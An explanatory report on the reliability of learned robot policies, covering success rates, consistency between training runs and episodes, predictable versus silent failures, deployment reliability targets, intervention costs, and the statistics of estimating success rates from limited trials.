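# Reliability of learned robot policies: consistent success and predictable failure

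## What reliability means for a learned robot policy

A learned robot policy is a controller that turns camera images and sensor readings into robot movements. It learns to do this from recorded examples or from practice, whereas a conventional industrial robot follows a program that an engineer wrote. Developers usually report a policy's performance as a success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the robot completes a task under a stated time limit and definition of success. Reliability also includes whether success is consistent from one attempt to the next and from one trained model to the next, and whether people can predict failures.

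Suppose a buyer watches a robot arm drop a ball into a basket in nine of ten trials. She now knows roughly how often it fails, but not which trial will fail or whether the gripper will close on air, the ball will land on the floor or the arm will stand still. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) reports a very similar test on a cheap tabletop arm. A policy called ACT, trained on 100 recordings of the task, succeeded in 37 of 40 trials. The trials were split evenly among four models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Three models succeeded in all ten of their trials, and the fourth failed three times. Cowling warns that a gap of this size could be chance, given how many comparisons the study makes. But a buyer of one arm gets only one model, and ten trials would not be enough to tell her whether it was one that fails more often.

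### How a learned policy is made and run

Most current policies begin with demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task, often by moving a second arm that the robot copies, while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands. Imitation learning then trains the model to give high probability to the movements the person made in each recorded situation. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) writes this as maximising the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, given the images, the robot's own joint readings and the instruction. This objective does not measure whether the robot finishes the task. A model that closely matches the recordings can still make small errors on the real robot and drift into positions that no demonstration covers.

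Reinforcement learning optimizes the policy for the outcome of the task. The robot attempts the task and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that raise the expected total reward. *RL Token* (2026) applies it on top of imitation learning, on the grounds that good demonstrations of high-precision tasks are hard to collect in quantity.

A vision-language-action model is a large pretrained policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions. It typically has two parts. A vision-language backbone encodes the images and the instruction. An "action expert" then uses that encoding to generate movements, starting from random noise and refining it in steps. Because of the noise, the same image can lead to different movements each time. Developers pretrain the model on many robots and tasks, then fine-tune it on recordings of the particular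 job.

Most policies predict a short sequence of future movements at once, called an action chunk. *Smooth Action Chunking via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning* (Nomura, Osa and colleagues, 2026) describes the action chunk as the standard interface of current policies. The model in *RL Token* predicts 50 actions, or one second of motion, and the robot carries out perhaps the first 20 before taking a new observation. Cowling's ACT models executed all 100 actions of each chunk, which at 30 actions a second means 3.3 seconds of movement planned from a single observation. If the robot is reaching for a ball and the ball rolls during that time, the arm still goes to the ball's old position.

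Training involves chance too. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A training run is one complete execution of the training procedure, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during the run. The robot always uses one checkpoint from one run, even when the published figure averages over several. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt by the robot from start to finish, and is called a trial when it serves as a test.

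### Four properties behind one number

Average success is the success rate over a stated set of conditions, ideally the operating conditions: the places, objects, lighting, weather and tasks the robot is approved for. Even this number depends on the time limit and the accuracy of the scoring. In Cowling's main comparison, nine episodes counted as failures because the ball was still in the gripper when they ended at 30 seconds. When Cowling checked the score sheet for all 1,340 episodes against the recordings, the number of successes fell from 473 to 463.

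Consistency between training runs is a property of the training recipe. To measure it, a developer trains several models on the same data with different seeds, tests them under the same conditions, and compares the spread of their success rates with the spread expected from chance alone. Cowling reports the ratio of these two spreads, so 1 means that the models differ no more than chance would predict. ACT scored 1.4, which is within the range of chance. Diffusion Policy, which generates movements by refining noise, scored 3.0, though from only two seeds at each amount of data. Tests that don't use the robot can miss such differences. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared four models of SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model, all trained on the same 200 demonstrations. Each model had ten trials, and the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of them, while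 the models' errors on held-back recordings differed by about 1%.

Consistency between episodes means that the same checkpoint, started from the same conditions, gets the same result. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) distinguishes variation between episodes from variation across training runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable formula, developed for software agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks. The formula averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is a task's success rate over several runs. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

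For the buyer, the formula distinguishes between two arms that both have a 90% success rate. The first always succeeds with the ball in nine of ten positions and always fails in the tenth, which gives it a consistency of 1. The second succeeds nine times in ten wherever the ball lies, which gives it a consistency of 0.64. The first is the better purchase because someone can fence off the tenth position. The score tends to be too high when each position is tested only a few times. With two trials per position, the second arm would score 0.82 on average.

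Cowling's real policies were closer to the second arm. In each of twelve pairs of tests, the same checkpoint faced the same ten ball placements twice, and the outcome changed for 40 of the 120 placements. Rabanser and colleagues' formula gives these results a consistency of 0.67. Independent draws at each pair's average success rate would have given about 0.63, so one success on a placement was weak evidence that the arm would succeed on it again.

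Predictability of failure is how well a forecast, made from information available at the time, separates the episodes that will fail from those that will succeed. The forecast can come from the policy's own confidence, from a person with a list of bad conditions, or from a failure detector, which is a program that monitors the running policy and raises an alarm. One standard measure is the fraction of all success-failure pairs in which the forecast gave the success better odds; guessing scores 0.5. For the arm that always fails in one position, a forecast based on position alone scores a perfect 1. For the other arm, that forecast is no better than guessing before the episode starts, but a camera might show the failure a few seconds in, when the gripper closes beside the ball. Inconsistent behaviour can therefore be predictable, provided that someone is watching and has time to act.

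### When a failure counts as predictable

A high forecasting score doesn't measure how bad a failure is or whether anyone can respond. For deployment, a predictable failure should be of a known kind, occur under known conditions, be signalled in time for someone to respond, and have bounded consequences.

To check whether a policy's failures are of known kinds, evaluators can list the kinds of failure before the trials, then count the failures that fit none of them. Cowling sorts 877 failures into arms that never started, grippers that closed without the ball, grips that slipped, collisions, and 48 others. That list came from the same trials, so it would have to be tested on the next batch.

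It is harder to measure whether failures occur under known conditions. The measure would be the share of failures that occur in circumstances someone had marked as risky in advance. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, writes that current vision-language-action models are sensitive to the shape, position and appearance of objects, lighting, the surrounding scene and the phrasing of the instruction. Changes in any of these can produce distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, which Agia notes may be too small for people to notice. Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, defines operating conditions more broadly as a "site envelope" that includes workflow rules, network quality and the limits of what the model can tell apart. Ando would also measure how fast a robot detects that it has left the envelope.

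The distinction between signalled and unsignalled failures is older than robot learning. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues draw it in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, and note that the detecting mechanism can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or by missing a failure. Roboticists commonly call an unsignalled failure a silent failure. The robot neither announces it nor stops for it, which is why it tends to do the most harm. (Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no service at all.) A test should measure the share of failures for which an alarm comes early enough for a safe stop or for help, along with the rate of false alarms. Agia counts an alarm at any moment of a failed episode as a correct detection and records its timing separately. In the test described here, an alarm raised after the glass has left the gripper should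 not count, because it comes too late to prevent the drop.

Bounding the consequences of failure requires a scale of severity and a limit on how severe a failure can be. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit the system provides when it works.

A failure can pass some of these tests but not others. In 94 of Cowling's 200 main trials with SmolVLA, the arm never started moving. This kind of failure has a name, and its consequence is that a ball stays on a table. A timer could signal it, but one in ten SmolVLA starts came after 16 seconds, so a timer short enough to be useful in a 30-second task would sometimes interrupt an arm that was about to move. Nobody could predict in which trials the arm would freeze.

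The same failure also shows how explaining a failure afterwards differs from predicting it. Cowling noticed that the demonstrations opened with a median of 2.8 seconds in which the operator had not yet moved. After this stretch was cut, Diffusion Policy failed to start in 15 of 150 trials, compared with 106 of 110 before. This is about as good as explanations of learned behaviour get, and it led to an easy fix. Yet π0.5, a larger vision-language-action model, learned from the same uncut recordings and never froze, so a buyer could not have used the explanation to predict which policy would freeze, let alone in which trials. Agia also treats the two tasks separately, using one method to detect failures during an episode and another to trace results back to influential demonstrations. A detector can be right even when nobody knows why. An explanation helps with prediction once it yields a condition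 that someone can check before the next episode.

### Reliability and safety

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Either can exist without the other. Across all policies and tests, Cowling's arm stayed put in 282 of 1,340 episodes. It endangered nobody and did no work, which makes it safe and useless. (Standing still is harmless for an empty gripper over a table. It would not be for a robot that froze while holding a load above someone's hands.)

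A robot arm clearing a dinner table could swing a knife past a seated person's face on the way to the sink, and the trial would still count as a success if every plate and knife arrived. Benchmarks suggest that milder safety violations are common in successful trials. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) added safety rules to existing simulated tasks, covering problems such as excessive contact, disturbed bystander objects and an unstable grip. Fifteen tabletop policies with mean success above 90% broke a rule in 18–28% of episodes, and in a kitchen simulation 38–56% of the successful episodes broke at least one. In *SafeStage* (2026), 23.90% of all rollouts completed the task while violating the assigned safety requirement, and a general reminder about safety in the prompt helped only a little. These percentages are poor estimates of danger to people, because a violation can be as minor as a nudged cup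 and the rates depend on where the benchmark's designers set the limits, but they are good evidence that a success rate doesn't show whether a policy completed the task safely.

The four tests of a predictable failure also miss unsafe successes, because nobody examines an episode that counts as a success. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the whole course of a task, not only its result. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, but leave it out of their overall reliability figure. The arithmetic supports this choice, since under their severity weights a system that commits one grave violation in 100 tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits one trivial violation in 25. Ando proposes treating safety as a gate, so that a robot below the threshold is not deployable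 however well it performs elsewhere.

Safety engineers had already seen reliability confused with safety in human organisations. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) observe that employees can compromise safety while doing their jobs very reliably in pursuit of production goals. Similarly, a policy trained only to finish its task can be reliable but unsafe.

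### The programmed arm as a comparison

Industrial buyers' idea of reliability comes from conventionally programmed robots. A programmed arm on an assembly line repeats the same path thousands of times a day, with fixtures holding each part in the same place. Once engineers have debugged the program, most remaining faults are mechanical, such as a worn gearbox, a cracked cable, or a gripper pad that has lost its friction. These faults develop with use, so maintenance crews can roughly estimate from hours of operation when the next one is due and plan around it. If a part is missing, the gripper closes on nothing in the same way each time, and a cheap sensor in the gripper detects it.

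A learned policy runs on the same kind of hardware, which wears in the same ways. However, its characteristic faults are what Avižienis and colleagues call development faults, which are present at delivery and lie dormant until some input activates them. Conventional software has such faults too, but an engineer can usually find the faulty lines and correct them. In a policy, the fault is spread over millions or billions of weights, and the input that activates it may be a shadow or an unfamiliar cup. Hours of running without failure are therefore weak evidence that the policy will still work if the lighting changes. The usual repair is more training, which can also change behaviour unrelated to the fault, so results from trials of the old model may not hold for the new one.

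## How rare and how visible failures must be

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how many episodes the robot runs, what its failures do, and who is there to deal with them. A buyer can use these facts to set a target before she tests anything. She counts the episodes in an hour or a day, sorts the possible failures by severity, and decides how often she could tolerate each kind. Dividing each frequency by the number of episodes in the same period gives the highest acceptable rate for that kind of failure.

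### From a use to a target

The figures in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named. If a warehouse arm picks 500 items an hour out of bins, and the site can spare someone for one intervention an hour, the arm can fail on at most one pick in 500, or 0.2%. A home robot that does 20 tasks a day does 140 a week, so if the household will tolerate one failure a week, the robot can fail on at most about 0.7% of its tasks.

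The buyer also has to decide what counts as an intervention. *Habilis-β* (2026), which tests a vision-language-action model in continuous runs of typically an hour, counts one whenever the robot overruns the time limit for a task or an operator aborts the run. Under this rule, dropping an item and picking it up again in time is not an intervention, but a conveyor jam that someone has to clear is, even though the policy did not cause it. If such jams use up half of the interventions allowed per hour, the policy can fail in at most 0.1% of picks.

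One failure an hour is tolerable only if each failure causes nothing worse than a short delay. Failures that cause damage or injury need separate, much lower limits. The table assumes the picking arm works 16 hours a day, six days a week.

| Severity | Picking arm may fail | Target per pick | Home robot may fail | Target per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | once an hour | 1 in 500 | once a week | 1 in 140 |
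| Damage | once a week | 1 in 48,000 | once a year | 1 in 7,300 |
| Injury | once a year among 1,000 robots | 1 in 2.5 billion | once a year among 1,000 robots | 1 in 7.3 million |

Both robots have the same allowance for injuries, but the target per episode is about 340 times stricter for the arm because it runs that many more episodes. Nobody could confirm a rate of one in 2.5 billion by trials. Even at a success rate of 90%, an uncertainty of 10 percentage points takes about 70 trials and an uncertainty of 2 points takes about 1,030, according to The Robot Report. Protection against injury therefore has to come mostly from measures that work whatever the policy does, such as fences and limits on speed and force, which safety standards cover.

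A buyer assessing the risk of damage should count only the episodes in which that damage can happen. Gonzalez, in *The 99.9% Chasm*, imagines a humanoid robot that spills hot coffee on the carpet once in every ten attempts. At two cups a day, it would spill every five days. A household that would accept one spill a year needs a robot that spills no more than one cup in 730, regardless of how well it does other tasks, such as folding laundry.

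### Targets for vehicles

Developers of automated vehicles usually set targets per mile or per hour, because rides vary so much in length, and compare them with human drivers' rates. Suppose human drivers in a city have one injury crash per million miles, and a developer wants to halve that rate to one per two million miles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that in February 2026 the company drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, or about ten miles a ride. At that length, the target is one injury crash per 200,000 rides, so a fleet of that size would still have about two a week if it met the target.

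The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to define their own acceptance criteria, taking account of any existing data on accidents and on the performance of careful human drivers. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which is one death in ten million hours, or in 300 million miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains that this figure comes from aggregated accident data and doesn't reflect how careful drivers perform. A vehicle could therefore meet it and still be more dangerous than a careful driver. The JRC adds that manufacturers may allow for the public's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and that it may be good practice to raise the standard over time.

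For reporting, the same regulation classes occurrences as critical or non-critical. A non-critical occurrence is an interruption or fault that affects safety without causing an accident or serious incident, and the category includes exchanges with a remote operator. A collision is critical if someone needs medical assistance, an airbag deploys or the physical damage exceeds a threshold. Two levels may be enough for reporting, but a developer who used them to set targets would set the same maximum rate for collisions that wreck a fence and collisions that break someone's leg.

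### The rates that companies ask for

People in the industry often cite 99.9% reliability, though much of the repetition comes from one vendor. In *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, Kahn (2026) interviewed Markus Wulfmeier, chief scientist of the warehouse-robot company Nomagic. Wulfmeier considers 80% basically useless in a real warehouse, and says that a robot often stops making economic sense if it needs a person even once an hour. By that standard, the allowance in the picking example is too generous. Nomagic's chief executive, Kacper Nowicki, describes 99.9% as the minimum needed to enter a customer's building.

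Gonzalez writes on Nomagic's website that an arm that picks 600 items an hour and fails 5% of the time has 30 accidents an hour. If each took two minutes to clear, clearing them would take one person's full time. (Gonzalez also says that going from 90% to 99.9% reduces errors by a factor of 50. The factor is 100; it would be 50 starting from 95%.) Gonzalez describes success as a warehouse that runs for 16 hours without a single intervention. At 99.9% and 600 picks an hour, the arm would still fail about ten times in those 16 hours. Even at 99.99%, it would have only a 38% chance of no failures, if failures are independent. Reaching the goal requires either a much lower failure rate or an arm that recovers from most failures unaided.

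The target applies to the whole installation, so the policy does not have to reach it alone. Nomagic told Kahn that its vision-language-action models do not reach 99.9% by themselves and that older, conventionally programmed software catches their errors.

Other engineers put more weight on the person who has to respond to a failure. In Machine Design's *Physical AI Hype vs Reality*, Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid-robot vendor Agility, argues that even 99% can count as a failure if the remaining 1% constantly requires human intervention. In *The 2 a.m. problem* (Buntz, 2026), Thomas Brown, an engineering director at Jabil, which builds robots for other companies, asks what happens when a robot breaks down at two in the morning. The arm that makes 500 picks an hour would make 4,000 in an eight-hour night shift. At 99.9% it would stop four times, possibly with nobody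 in the building. A site that could accept one stop a night would need 99.975%. Roland Brack, the only customer quoted here, told Kahn that the Nomagic arms at his Swiss online retailer run autonomous shifts through nights and Sundays, but he gave no failure rate.

Brown also considers 99.9% "exponentially more difficult" than 80%. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. By that rule, when a robot succeeds 90% of the time, a third of the work needed to reach 99.9% is done. Both claims are impressions from experience, but they give a buyer good reason to ask how long the last improvement took before believing a date for the next.

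### How steps multiply

Reliability targets are harder to meet on long tasks because every step has to succeed. If clearing a table takes ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds in about 60% of episodes (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 90%. A home robot allowed to fail in 0.7% of its ten-step tasks can fail in only about 0.07% of steps.

This multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, so that a step's chance of success is the same whatever happened before it. Developers who test each step from a tidy starting position can't assume this. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, trained one policy to put a cube into a tray and another to take it out, so that a cheap arm could practise without anyone resetting the scene. The placing policy succeeded in 10 of 10 trials from hand-placed starts, but in only 28 of 47 attempts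 when the two policies alternated. In earlier alternating runs, it had failed all five attempts because each episode began wherever the arm had last stopped. Returning the arm to its home position between episodes fixed that problem.

If the robot notices a failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, a step's success rate rises from 95% to 99.75%, and ten such steps in a row succeed 97.5% of the time. The second attempt does sometimes have the same chance. In Telrandhe and Sharma's loop, placing attempts that came right after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same share as placing attempts overall, though 13 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

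Retrying helps much less if the cause of the failure persists. The automation vendor Vention claims, according to Machine Design, that its bin-picking system succeeds on 99% of first picks, retries the others and handles five parts a minute. That is 300 parts an hour, with three missed on the first pick. If second attempts also succeed 99% of the time, one part every 33 hours is still in the bin after two tries. If the gripper cannot hold the missed parts, a person has to handle all three each hour.

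When steps share a cause of failure, multiplying their success rates can also underestimate the success rate of the whole task. If sunlight in the camera ruins all ten steps in 5% of episodes, and nothing else goes wrong, each step succeeds 95% of the time and so does the whole task. But the failures then come in clusters. Encord's *What Does It Actually Take to Trust a Robot in Production?*, a vendor's account of a discussion among roboticists, reports that performance at Nomagic drops when winter brings big puffer jackets into the warehouse. Suppose an arm fails in 0.1% of picks for ten months and in 0.7% for the other two. Its average over the year is 0.2%, but at 500 picks an hour it needs 3.5 interventions an hour during those two months. The buyer should require the robot to meet the target in the worst month as well as over the year.

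Some causes of failure affect every robot on a site. Samuel Pasquier of Cisco, which sells network equipment, warns in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* that even short network disruptions can stop operations. If the robots also request help over that network, an outage can turn signalled failures into silent ones.

Independence also determines whether a developer can split a target that is too strict to test directly into looser ones that can be tested separately. The JRC accepts this for vehicles when a failure requires several sufficiently independent faults to coincide. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million, so the developer can test each sensor separately. Thick fog can hamper both sensors at once, so their misses are no longer independent and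 the one-in-a-million figure does not hold.

### Comparing silent and signalled failures

So far, an arm that stops and calls for help has counted the same as one that ships an empty box. The call takes a minute of somebody's time, while the empty box leads to a complaint, a replacement and a search for the pick that went wrong. A buyer can compare policies that differ in this way by assigning a cost to each kind of failure.

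Suppose that a request for help carries a penalty of 1 and a silent failure a penalty of 50. Policy A fails in 2% of episodes, always silently, so its average penalty per episode is 0.02 × 50 = 1.00. Policy B fails in 5% of episodes but signals 90% of those failures, so its average penalty is 0.045 × 1 + 0.005 × 50 = 0.295. This is less than a third of A's penalty, even though B fails two and a half times as often.

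The 50 is a guess, and A would be the better choice if the true figure were low enough. If help costs *h* and a silent failure costs *s*, A costs 0.02*s* and B costs 0.045*h* + 0.005*s*, so B is cheaper whenever *s* is more than three times *h*. A parcel that lands crooked on a conveyor may cost less than that, but a pan left on a hot stove would cost far more.

Each false alarm adds 1 to B's cost. If a silent failure costs 5, A has the lower total cost once B raises false alarms in more than 3% of episodes. If a silent failure costs 50, that threshold rises to 70%. No warehouse would keep an arm that called for help needlessly in most of its picks, so the assumption that every request costs the same must be wrong.

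### The cost to the people who answer

Frequent requests for help may wear out the people who answer them. On the picking arm, B would ask for help 22.5 times an hour and fail silently another 2.5 times, while A would fail silently ten times. B is cheaper, but both are far from the target of one intervention an hour. In the home, B would ask for help about six times a week and fail silently every ten days. A household may well prefer that to A's silent failure every two or three days.

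To include the burden in the model, let each request cost 1 + *kr*, where *r* is the number of requests a person receives per hour and *k* is the extra cost each one adds. B then costs 0.045(1 + *kr*) + 0.25 per episode, which reaches A's 1.00 when a request costs about 17 times its original amount. Tiredness alone would rarely raise the cost of a request that much.

Fatigue has a larger effect if it leads people to give wrong answers or none. Suppose a share *m* of requests goes wrong this way, and each of these adds the cost of a silent failure to that of the request. This adds 2.25*m* to B's cost, and B loses its advantage when *m* reaches 31%. If requests have also become five times as expensive, B loses it at 23%. A site would have to estimate *k* and *m* from its own records, for instance by comparing answers from early and late in a shift.

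Remote assistance can also go wrong on the road. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a case investigated by the US National Transportation Safety Board in which a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The senator's office asked seven vehicle companies how often such assistants step in, and all seven refused to say. Waymo publishes its staffing, with about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. At 400,000 rides a week, one request per ride would give each assistant about 34 requests an hour, so the vehicles could not request help much more than once per ride unless most answers took only seconds.

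A limit on help should cover both the number of requests and the time they take. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of time steps in which an intervention is active, averaged over episodes. The rate is useful for deciding how many people to employ, but it is the same for one ten-minute repair as for twenty 30-second questions, which interrupt a person twenty times. Interventions vary widely in length even on a simple task. On Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, resets that the robot requested averaged 8.8 seconds, while one repair took 130 seconds.

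Some requests for help are unnecessary because the robot would do just as well by trying again. Telrandhe and Sharma tested a rule that made the robot call a person after two consecutive failures. The arm needed 0.29 interventions per success with the rule and 0.14 without it, and the rule saved no robot time. The comparison covers only five sessions, and most of the extra human time went on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which can happen with or without the rule. They then replayed the logs with a different rule, under which the robot requests help only if a fresh start would raise the chance of success enough to justify the person's time. With a success valued at 50 seconds of robot time, and human and robot time weighted equally, the chance had to rise by about 17 percentage points. At all ten decision points, the estimated chance was lower after a fresh start than after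 a retry, so the rule never triggered a request.

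## Estimating a success rate from a limited number of trials

A buyer who will accept one failure in 500 picks from a picking arm still has to find out whether a particular policy is that reliable. Real trials are slow because a person has to reset the scene after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the feasible number at about 10 to 60 per setting. Testers can use a careful procedure to keep those trials from favouring one result, and statistics to estimate how much of the result could still be luck.

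### The test procedure

The tester writes down what counts as success and how long the robot has before the first trial, so that she can't choose the most flattering definition after seeing the results. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu et al., 2025), robots at the Toyota Research Institute had to turn a mug the right way up. The best policy succeeded in 88% of real trials when operators decided when to give up, but in 50% when the researchers applied their simulator's fixed time limit to the same trials. The success rate also depends on how many attempts the robot gets. *HyperSim* (Dong, Luo et al., 2026), which tested a humanoid robot moving parts out of a deep bin, distinguishes success on the first attempt from success within three. A buyer needs the first-attempt figure if the conveyor doesn't stop for retries.

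Next, the tester draws the starting conditions at random from the operating conditions, so that she can't favor object placements where the robot does well. She gives every policy the same list so that none gets easier starts. To reproduce each start on a real table, Barreiros and colleagues laid a picture of the intended scene over the live camera image, and operators moved the objects until the two matched. The operators still sometimes misplaced an object or left one out.

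Trials of different policies should be interleaved. If policy A runs in the morning and policy B in the afternoon, a difference in their results may come from the change in sunlight. To avoid this, Barreiros and colleagues grouped their trials into bundles, each with one trial of every policy from the same starting condition, in random order. A change in the room therefore affected all the policies about equally.

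The people who run and score the trials should not know which policy is running the robot. In the Toyota study, operators ended a trial when the robot succeeded, behaved dangerously, or had made no progress for a while. An operator who knew which policy was the new one might wait a few seconds longer before ending its trials.

The tester also keeps video, commands and timings for every trial, including aborted ones. This prevents inconvenient trials from being left out, and it lets her rescore the test under a different time limit, as in the mug example. Missing trials bias the estimate most when the cause of the missing data also made the robot fail, such as a computer crash mid-episode.

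Finally, someone else checks a sample of the scores to catch labeling mistakes. In the Toyota study, people who had not run the trials re-checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts. They disagreed with 2.31% of the success labels, or about 17 rollouts, and with 6.25% of the answers on the more detailed score sheets. Errors at that rate barely affect a comparison between policies that succeed half the time, but they would ruin a test against a strict target. If an arm truly failed in 0.2% of picks, and scorers got 2.31% of both successes and failures wrong, the recorded failure rate would be 2.5%. A pick is easier to judge than a breakfast tray, and a warehouse can check it with a scale or a barcode scanner, but measuring a failure rate of one in 500 still requires labels that are wrong far less often than one time in 500.

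### From a count to an interval

The usual model treats trials as independent tosses of a biased coin, each with the same unknown probability *p* of success. The probability of *k* successes in *n* trials is then given by the binomial formula:

n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A policy with a true success rate of 90% succeeds exactly 18 times in only 29% of 20-trial tests. It succeeds all 20 times in 12% of them, and 16 times or fewer in 13%.

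The tester instead has a result, 18 successes in 20 trials, and wants to know which values of the true success rate *p* are compatible with it. A common shortcut takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 77% to 103%. The upper end is impossible and the lower end is too optimistic, because the shortcut calculates the standard error as if the true rate were the observed 90%.

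The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), comes from that same *p*. Solving for the two endpoints gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 successes in 20, this is (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or about 70% to 97%. The result fits a policy that fails three times in 100 and also one that fails 30 times in 100. Over many tests, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

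Published success rates often have intervals about this wide. Dong and colleagues report a 95% success rate for their best policy on a fixed set of 20 trials. That is 19 successes, with a Wilson interval of 76% to 99%.

### What a perfect score proves

When a policy never fails during a test, the upper limit on its failure rate is simpler to calculate. If the failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any *q* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest remaining *q* satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

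Succeeding in 50 out of 50 trials is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, which is 30 times the picking arm's limit. The Wilson interval reaches 7% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side. For very small tests, the approximation overestimates the upper limit, so the exact equation is better. For Cowling's three ACT models, which each succeeded in all ten trials, the exact equation gives an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate.

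To show that an arm fails in less than 0.2% of picks, a tester needs about 3/0.002 = 1,500 picks without a failure, which takes three hours at 500 picks an hour. The home robot that may fail once in 140 tasks needs 420 tasks without a failure, or three weeks at 20 a day. In general, showing that something happens less than once in a given period takes three such periods without it. Confirming a limit of one damaged item a week therefore takes three weeks. Confirming a limit of one injury a year among 1,000 robots would take three years of running the whole fleet, which amounts to deploying it. The same rule gives the number of miles that an automated vehicle would have to drive.

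A good policy can easily fail such a test. If an arm's true failure rate is 0.1%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 picks without a failure. The tester can allow for some failures by planning a longer test. With one failure permitted, she needs about 2,370 picks to support the same claim, and with two, about 3,150. But she has to choose how many failures to permit in advance. If she starts with 1,500 picks and extends the test each time the arm fails, she gives it several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

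The rule also assumes that the picks are independent. If a test consists of 15 products picked 100 times each, and the policy either always succeeds or always fails on a given product, 1,500 successful picks amount to only 15 independent results. The arm could still fail on up to 18% of the site's products. Picks made in July, however many there are, also don't test the policy on the puffer jackets that arrive in winter.

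### Comparing two policies

Comparing two policies is less certain than measuring one, because chance affects both results. If two policies both have a true success rate of 80%, their results will differ by at least four successes in about 16% of tests with 20 trials of each. A difference between 18 successes and 14 could therefore be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and 90%, a tester needs about 200 trials of each policy.

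Testing two policies from the same starting conditions can help, because the tester can compare them start by start. Only the starts where one succeeds and the other fails show which is better. Dong and colleagues report that one policy, π0, succeeded in 75% of trials after training on simulated data and in 95% when the training data also included a few dozen human demonstrations. Both versions were tested from the same 20 starts, so they succeeded 15 and 19 times. The strongest evidence for the demonstrations would be if the results differed on only four starts and the version trained with demonstrations succeeded on all four. Even then, if the two versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to succeed on any of those starts, and one or the other would succeed on all four 12.5% of the time. The improvement is plausible, but these trials alone don't establish it.

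Similar scores in a limited number of trials do not show that two policies are equally reliable. *Copper-Policy* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports testing a policy on 50 computer-generated starts for each of three real tasks, and describes its average score of 96.3% as comparable to that of π0.5. If those averages are plain success rates over 150 trials, even identical scores would be consistent with a true difference of about four percentage points, so one policy could be failing more than twice as often as the other.

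### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Because trials are expensive, testers are tempted to stop as soon as the result looks good, which makes them more likely to overestimate the success rate. If a policy's true success rate is 80%, a fixed test of 20 trials has a 21% chance of showing a rate of at least 90%. If the tester instead checks after ten trials, stops if nine or more have succeeded, and otherwise continues to 20, the chance rises to 41%, because there are two opportunities to reach 90% by luck.

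The same problem affects comparisons. A statistical test with a 5% chance of a false positive has about a 14% chance if the tester runs it at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result. Snyder and colleagues point out that adding trials to an inconclusive test and running it again also raises the chance of a false positive, even when the tester acts in good faith.

Sequential tests are designed to allow repeated looks at the results. In STEP, the version proposed by Snyder and colleagues, the tester first chooses an acceptable error rate, say 5%, and a maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, one per policy, she needs only the number of successes for each policy and the number of pairs so far. She uses a rule worked out in advance to decide whether to declare the new policy better, declare the old one better or continue. The rule keeps the chance of falsely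 declaring the new policy better at any of the looks below 5%, whatever the two true success rates are.

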